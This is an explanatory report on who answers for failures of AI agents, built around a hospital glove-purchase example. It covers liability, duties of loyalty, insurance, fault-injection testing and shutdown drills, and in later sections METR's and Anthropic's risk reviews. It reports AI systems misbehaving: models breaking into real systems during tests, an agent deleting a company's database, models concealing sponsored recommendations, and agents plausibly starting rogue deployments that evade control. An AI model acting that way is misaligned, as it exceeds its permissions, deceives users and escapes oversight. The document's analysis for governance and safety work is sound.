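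The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. The appeal concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court held that, on the facts presented, the user, not the AI tool, accessed Amazon's website. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

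The ruling did not end the lawsuit, because the court of appeals sent the case back for further proceedings (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. This accusation could matter a good deal, because the decision about who accessed the website depended on how the assistant worked.

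Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Constantin reports that Amazon's objections included Muse not identifying itself and appearing to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that it could not see passwords. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed".

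That wording suggests a risk for the hospital. If a supplier's terms prohibit AI agents, the customer who accepted them may be the one in breach. Asha's permission might protect the agent's vendor from a hacking claim, but it would not oblige the supplier to serve the agent. The hospital should check each approved supplier's terms before letting the agent use its website.

### Dividing the cost of the gloves

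Who pays for the gloves depends on facts the example hasn't yet specified. Suppose the supplier was honest. Its product page correctly described the gloves as unfit for medical examinations, and its agent never mentioned the finance team. The hospital's IT department left the supplier limit off the ordering subagent's token. The supplier delivered what the hospital ordered, so it owes nothing. Its returns policy lets the hospital send the gloves back for a 20% fee, so the hospital loses $960 plus shipping.

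In another version of the case, the hospital did set the supplier limit, but a fault in the vendor's harness dropped it when issuing the subagent's token. The supplier falsely described the gloves as suitable for examinations. The hospital rejected them and bought suitable gloves elsewhere for $5,600. Under the sales law of most US states, a seller's description of its goods can be a warranty, so the supplier would owe the hospital a refund of $4,800 plus the extra $800 for the replacements.

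If the supplier has disappeared, the hospital can seek compensation from the vendor. It can claim only the wasted $4,800, because it would have paid $5,600 for proper gloves even if the harness had worked. It needs records of the limit it set and the token the harness issued. If the rental contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, or $3,000, the hospital would lose the remaining $1,800.

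| | Honest supplier, hospital's mistake | False description, vendor's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer pays | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| Agent vendor pays | Nothing | Nothing if the supplier pays; otherwise $3,000 |
| Hospital loses | $960 and shipping | Nothing if the supplier pays; otherwise $1,800 |
| Supplier pays | Nothing | $5,600, if the hospital can find it |

The model developer probably pays nothing in either case. It has no contract with the hospital, and most US courts would not hear a negligence claim against it for purely financial loss. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. The gap does little harm here because the mistakes were in the token and the product description. It would matter more if a flaw in a model made the agents of a thousand hospitals ignore their lists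 of approved suppliers. Each hospital's loss might be too small to justify a lawsuit, so the developer might never have to pay for the losses, even though only it could fix the flaw.

### Making the deployer pay

One proposal is to make the organisation that deploys an agent pay for any harm the agent causes, even if the organisation was not careless. The hospital would compensate the injured patient and then try to recover the money from the supplier or the vendor. Burgess (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, using promise theory, a method for analysing systems of independent actors. Burgess argues that whoever receives something can refuse it, so responsibility moves down the chain. A model recommends an action, the software around it determines whether the action is taken, and the agent's owner is ultimately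 responsible.

But being able to refuse doesn't help an owner much if they can't tell that anything is wrong. The hospital can't inspect the model's training and may not be able to inspect the harness. If the hospital paid for every failure, the companies that could fix the software would have less reason to.

A supporter of deployer liability could answer that an injured patient should not have to work out which company's component failed, and that the hospital is better placed to pursue the vendor. That argument is persuasive for injuries to outsiders, provided the hospital can recover the money from the vendor. A law on deployer liability would therefore also need to limit how far vendors can cap their own liability by contract.

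### Duties of loyalty

A fiduciary must put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from August 2026, would impose fiduciary duties on both the companies that train the underlying models and those that offer agents to users. In June, US Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which would create fiduciary-style duties that users could not waive, according to Forkast.

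These duties mainly address conflicts of interest. Cheong and colleagues cite a study of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. If the hospital's vendor were a fiduciary and secretly took a commission from the glove supplier, the hospital could claim the commission. But a duty of loyalty would not have prevented the $4,800 loss in the original example, because the people involved were careless and had not acted corruptly.

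The idea is becoming more popular, but its supporters disagree about who should owe the duty. Pei (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Agents*, reviewed 62 academic, policy and practitioner sources and found a "fiduciary turn". The sources increasingly expect loyalty from the AI agent itself, as though it were separate from the company that provides it, and often treat the user as its principal. Pei calls such mandates "ill-defined or even hollow" and warns that they can hide how much control the provider keeps. The hospital could then be responsible for behaviour that only the vendor can change, while the duty of loyalty would fall on software that cannot be held to it.

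The review covers what people have written about agents, so it doesn't establish how courts will treat them. It ends with a research agenda rather than a rule, and one of the open questions is when a user's reliance on an agent deserves legal protection. The warning is still convincing, because a duty that nobody can enforce does little good.

Placing the duty on a company, as the Stanford brief does, answers much of this criticism. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also concludes that the duty must lie elsewhere because an AI agent cannot owe one. But *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) recounts an earlier debate about digital platforms, in which Khan and Pozen argued that a company cannot reconcile loyalty to users with its duty to shareholders. Tuch replied that the law routinely governs fiduciaries with several principals, and that the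 objection confuses a firm's duties with those of its managers.

The duties can also be made specific enough to test. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns five of them into events an evaluator can look for in a log. For example, an agent breaches confidentiality if it reveals the highest price its principal would pay. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) tests loyalty as a matter of contract. Tests like these would give a court something definite to examine, but they would be less useful for detecting an agent's slight preference for a business partner's products, which might show up only across thousands of purchases.

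### Compulsory insurance

Another proposal is to require insurance for agents, as most countries do for cars. This would ensure that money was available for people who were harmed, and insurers could charge less to hospitals that kept their agents' permissions narrow. Suppose one purchase in 2,000 goes wrong and the average loss is $4,000. The expected loss is $2 per purchase, so an insurer that charged $3 could cover its claims and some expenses.

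This calculation works best when failures are independent, but agents that share a model's flaws tend to fail together. If a model update caused agents at 5,000 hospitals to waste $4,800 per hospital on the same morning, an insurer covering all of them could owe $24 million. Insurers also have little past data for setting prices, and new models quickly make that data outdated.

Neither problem rules out insurance. Insurers already cover hurricanes, which damage thousands of homes at once, by limiting payouts and buying insurance of their own. Governments could cover the most extreme losses. For the first few years, prices would probably match each hospital's risk only roughly, so insurance would be better at compensating people than at rewarding careful hospitals.

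### Legal personhood

A more radical idea is to let people sue the agent itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes two models of accountability from Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh. One ties each agent to a legally responsible human, and the other makes the agent a legal person with its own assets to pay judgments against it. Under the second model, the purchasing agent might hold $20,000, and an injured patient could claim from that.

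If AI agents were legal persons, companies might limit their own liability by giving risky work to an agent with very little money. Lawmakers could require each agent to hold a minimum amount, but they could protect injured people just as well by requiring the company to set aside that money, without making the software a legal person. Subagents add another difficulty, because an orchestrator with 300 of them would have to divide its assets among them or be liable for all of them.

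In an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but each has acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without any such person. Requiring every agent to have a human officeholder would meet this objection, but it would also make personhood largely unnecessary, because the officeholder would do much the same job as a named owner such as Daniel.

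*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a middle course in which AI agents are "legal actors" with their own duties but are not legal persons. Developers would design them to refuse illegal instructions, even from their principals. This might prevent some harm, but a person or company would still have to pay when an agent failed to refuse.

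## Testing and auditing the arrangements, up to catastrophic risk

Contracts and liability rules can settle who pays for the gloves. But to find out whether his arrangements would catch the next bad purchase, Daniel has to make things go wrong on purpose, in a test where no real money can leave the hospital.

### Planting errors and reconstructing purchases

Daniel can slip orders he knows are wrong into the buyers' approval queue and count how many they stop. The ordering system would refuse these orders even if a buyer approved them. Anthropic's experiment on approval fatigue used the same method.

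The planted errors should vary, and they should be rare enough that buyers don't start looking for them. One order might substitute vinyl gloves for nitrile, and another might come from an unapproved supplier. Some should appear late in a long session, when attention is lowest. Daniel also has to count false alarms, the good orders that buyers reject.

Buyers who miss some bad orders can still get a perfect score by chance. If they miss a share p of bad orders, the chance that they catch all n planted ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. A team that misses one in ten would catch 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time. To be 95% confident that buyers miss fewer than one in twenty, Daniel would need to see them catch 59 in a row.

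The same test gives a rough estimate of how many real errors got through. Suppose the buyers catch 16 of 20 planted errors and also find eight real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the buyers caught about 80% of the real ones too, so there were about ten and they missed about two. That estimate is probably too low, since Daniel can only plant kinds of error that he has thought of.

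To test the records, Daniel can give the files on a finished purchase to someone who had no part in it and ask them to trace it as he traced the gloves, using only those files. If they have to ask Asha what she remembers, the records fail the test. Daniel should pick the purchases from the bank statement, because the agents' own log may be missing some.

### Breaking handoffs and rehearsing a shutdown

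A handoff is any point where one agent or person passes work to another. Asha's purchase has eight: her instruction, three instructions to subagents, three reports back, and the exchange with the supplier's agent. In a test environment, Daniel could introduce four kinds of fault at each handoff: a missing field, an outdated specification, a false claim of approval, and a duplicate message. That makes 32 tests. Agents behave differently from run to run, so he might repeat each test ten times, for 320 runs.

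Testing one fault at a time can miss failures that occur only when two faults combine. The original purchase combined a token without a supplier limit and a claim of approval that no agent checked. The 32 faults form 496 pairs, too many to test by hand, so Daniel would start with pairs that have already occurred or that share a cause.

Before a shutdown drill, an engineer makes one subagent hang so that it ignores the stop signal. During the drill, the agents buy from a dummy supplier, and someone asks Asha, without warning, to stop them. The engineer then notes when the last action happened, tries every old token and looks for processes still running. Meanwhile, the buyers have to get gloves by phone. At least one drill should take place while Daniel is away, because a procedure that only he understands will fail without him.

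The results might look like this. The scorecard, including its pass marks, is invented:

| Test | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Buyers stop at least 18 of 20 bad orders and reject at most 5 of 100 good ones | 15 of 20; 3 of 100 | Fail |
| Reconstruction | An outsider explains 5 of 5 purchases, each within an hour | 4 of 5; one record lacked the token's limits | Fail |
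| Faults at handoffs | No order to an unapproved supplier in 320 runs | 6 such orders, all after the approved list went missing | Fail |
| Shutdown | Last action within 60 seconds, no surviving process, every old token refused | 41 seconds, none surviving, all refused | Pass |
| Manual takeover | Buyers order suitable gloves within two hours | 90 minutes | Pass |

Daniel should set the pass marks before the tests, when nobody has a result to defend. He also shouldn't average the scores, because a fast shutdown does not make up for buyers who miss a quarter of bad orders. To prevent more orders like the six unapproved ones, the ordering system itself could check each supplier against the approved list. It would then no longer matter if a message left out the list. Daniel would have to rerun the tests after this change, since the new check might block legitimate orders.

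### Why agents that pass their own tests can fail together

Suppose one tester finds that the negotiator reports suppliers' messages accurately, and another finds that the ordering subagent places approved orders correctly, so both agents pass. When the two work together and a supplier falsely claims that an order was approved, the negotiator accurately reports the claim and the ordering subagent places the unapproved order.

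Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe as a group. They describe six ways a group can fail even when one organisation controls all of it. Errors can cascade from agent to agent, and messages can lose information or go round in loops. Agents may reinforce one another's mistakes, or make wrong assumptions about what the others know. Agents that each pursue a sensible goal may produce a bad result overall, and agents built on similar models may all fail on the same input.

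Shared flaws undermine the common practice of having one agent check another. Suppose three agents review every order and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, one in 1,000 bad orders gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they run on the same model and miss the same orders, one in ten does. Each agent's miss rate is 10% in both cases, so a tester has to record which orders each agent missed and see whether they overlap.

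Testing the whole system is expensive and, with real suppliers, risky, so the 2025 report recommends testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to harm. The hospital might begin with a simulated supplier, then replay real suppliers' messages, then allow live purchases of up to $200. These tests don't cover the supplier's own agent, because the hospital can't plant faults in it. In their later framework, Reid and colleagues list methods for evaluating several agents together among the remaining research gaps.

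### What published guidance asks deployers to show

Three sets of guidance from governments and industry overlap with Daniel's tests. The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in January 2026, is the closest to a theory of accountability. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and tell users what they are responsible for. A hospital could use its planted-error results as evidence that its human approvals work.

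Guidance from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) treats agents mainly as a security problem. It favours gradual adoption, starting with low-risk tasks and narrow access. The relevant evidence would be a list of each agent's permissions and a record of the tests it passed before receiving more permissions.

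The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, from a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, catalogues threats such as insecure communication between agents, abuse of identity and privileges, and cascading failures. It is the most useful of the three for choosing which faults to inject, but it gives less guidance on who should be accountable for the result. All three are voluntary, so a hospital can follow them without having to show its results to anyone.

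### What developers disclose

A hospital that rents its agent also depends on the vendor's tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what developers publish about such tests. It covers 30 widely used, general-purpose agents that were available by the end of 2025, selected from 95 candidates. Thirteen were platforms for automating business tasks, twelve were chat products with tools, and five operated a browser or a device. The researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent from public material and did not test the agents themselves.

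Eight of the 45 facts concerned safety, which made 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them (56%). Some of the other counts bear directly on Asha's system:

| What the researchers looked for | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A safety report on the agent itself, beyond its underlying model | 4 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
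| No information about testing by third parties | 23 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI | 21 |

Business platforms, the category most like the hospital's purchasing agent, had the largest share of missing safety information, at 66%. Some offered only a way to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Four products that run autonomously had no documented way to stop them.

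A missing document doesn't prove that a company skipped a test, and some vendors may show customers unpublished results. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The index also describes products as of December 2025, and several have changed since. Still, there is little sign of a general move towards openness. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the average score on a separate index of transparency among model developers fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

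### From a bad purchase to a catastrophe

The worst outcome of Asha's glove purchase is a patient with an allergic reaction. Some researchers worry that similar failures of accountability could contribute to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI. Their concern is based on features of agents that matter little in a purchase like Asha's.

The same flaw can exist in many agents at once, since nearly all those that Staufer and colleagues studied relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A flaw that appears only in rare conditions could pass every organisation's tests and then surface everywhere when those conditions arise. Agents also act quickly. One deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, and a large group could do far more in the time it takes a person to read an alert.

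The most serious concern involves agents that do AI research, writing code and running experiments for the company that will train their successors. According to a list of criticisms of Anthropic reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Claude already "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. The figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and people supervise the work. If an agent with an undetected flaw helped build both its successor and the tests for that successor, the flaw could carry over and the tests could miss it. If the company then judged its own safety, it would be both the actor and the forum in Bovens's definition, and nobody else could ask questions.

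METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied part of this scenario at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* asked whether the companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It examined whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity. METR concluded that they could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust against attempts to find and stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

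Some steps on the way to a catastrophe have happened, and others are conjecture:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Many organisations depend on the same few models | Observed |
| Agents do damage before anyone can intervene | Observed, on a small scale |
| Agents enter outside systems, and their developer notices months later | Observed |
| Agents carry out much of a developer's own AI research | Observed |
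| Agents start a small rogue deployment inside a developer | Judged plausible by METR |
| A rogue deployment survives serious attempts to stop it | Conjecture |
| A flaw passes to a successor and escapes its tests | Conjecture |
| The result is catastrophic | Conjecture |

The evidence for late detection comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four cases, Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across transcripts the search had missed and discovered the fourth case, a break-in from January.

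Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including subagents' logs. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company found no further case of similar severity. The episode is a good argument for outside scrutiny, because preparing for that scrutiny exposed the gap before METR had drawn any conclusion. It also shows how much a developer now relies on a model to check models' conduct. There may be no better option, since no person could read 9.2 million transcripts, but the reviewer could miss a weakness it shares with the agents.

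### The case that ordinary controls are enough

A sceptic can point out that every observed step had an ordinary cause and remedy. A proper network block would have kept the Claude models off the internet. A narrower token, or the delay that Railway later added, would have saved PocketOS's database. Neither fix requires a new theory of accountability. A catastrophe also requires every step in the table, so stopping any one of them would prevent it. Banks and airlines have long controlled fast, complex systems with separated duties, records, inspections and drills, and AI developers can use all of these.

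This is persuasive for the hospital. Its agents have few permissions, and it can stop them without harming anyone if the buyers can still use a phone. It is less persuasive for the companies that build the most capable models. Ordinary controls only help while they are working, and some have failed without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter meant to help prevent misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another disclosed lapse, in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unrestricted and unmonitored.

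So the sceptic may well be right about which controls are needed and still be too confident that they are in place. Someone outside the company has to check whether they are.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers February to July 2026, raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The report claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

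METR published its assessment of that argument on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards or to training meant to align the models. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

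If the risk is low because the models cannot yet do much harm, it will rise as they improve unless ordinary controls improve too. Measuring the models' improvement is also becoming harder, as METR staff reported in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions, but readers have to take both points on trust.

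Anthropic has since given METR more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. The first assessments followed on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

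METR had more access, but Anthropic redacted from public view most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of the difference redaction can make. Anthropic's public report said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version said that exceeding this factor seemed plausible, and METR calculated that one of its indicators implied 1.97.

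Some critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged the ties. It also wrote that it had let the four companies in an earlier study withdraw silently. It said it had left some unflattering claims out of that study that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations.

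Gyges is right about authority. METR can ask questions and publish a judgement, which meets two parts of Bovens's definition, but it cannot impose consequences. Its work is still useful because it told the public that Anthropic's reasoning was weaker than its conclusion, which the company would have had little reason to say in those terms.

### What outside auditors can compel

A formal system of AI audits has begun to take shape in the United States. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the government's preferred name for AI. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, the companies agreed that by the end of the month each would form an internal team to monitor the safety of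 its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Standards for controls and reviews by company boards follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

The accord is voluntary, and a company that misses a date faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to police themselves. But the White House was considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

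Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first law in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. METR gave its forecast for rogue deployments in months, so the models could change a great deal before the first audit.

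| Outside check | Who is subject to it | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | Anthropic, by agreement | Nothing; Anthropic could veto publication |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Nothing by law |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An independent audit every year from 2028 |
| The hospital's own contract | The agent's vendor | Whatever the vendor agreed to |

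An audit of a model's developer would probably not have caught the faults behind the glove purchase, which involved a token, an unchecked message and an incomplete instruction. For faults like these, the hospital has to rely on its contract. Before it rents the agent, it could ask for the vendor's test results, permission to inject faults and run shutdown drills on the vendor's system, and access to the logs for an auditor of its choice. A vendor may refuse a small customer some of these terms, but hospitals that buy together would have a better chance of getting them.
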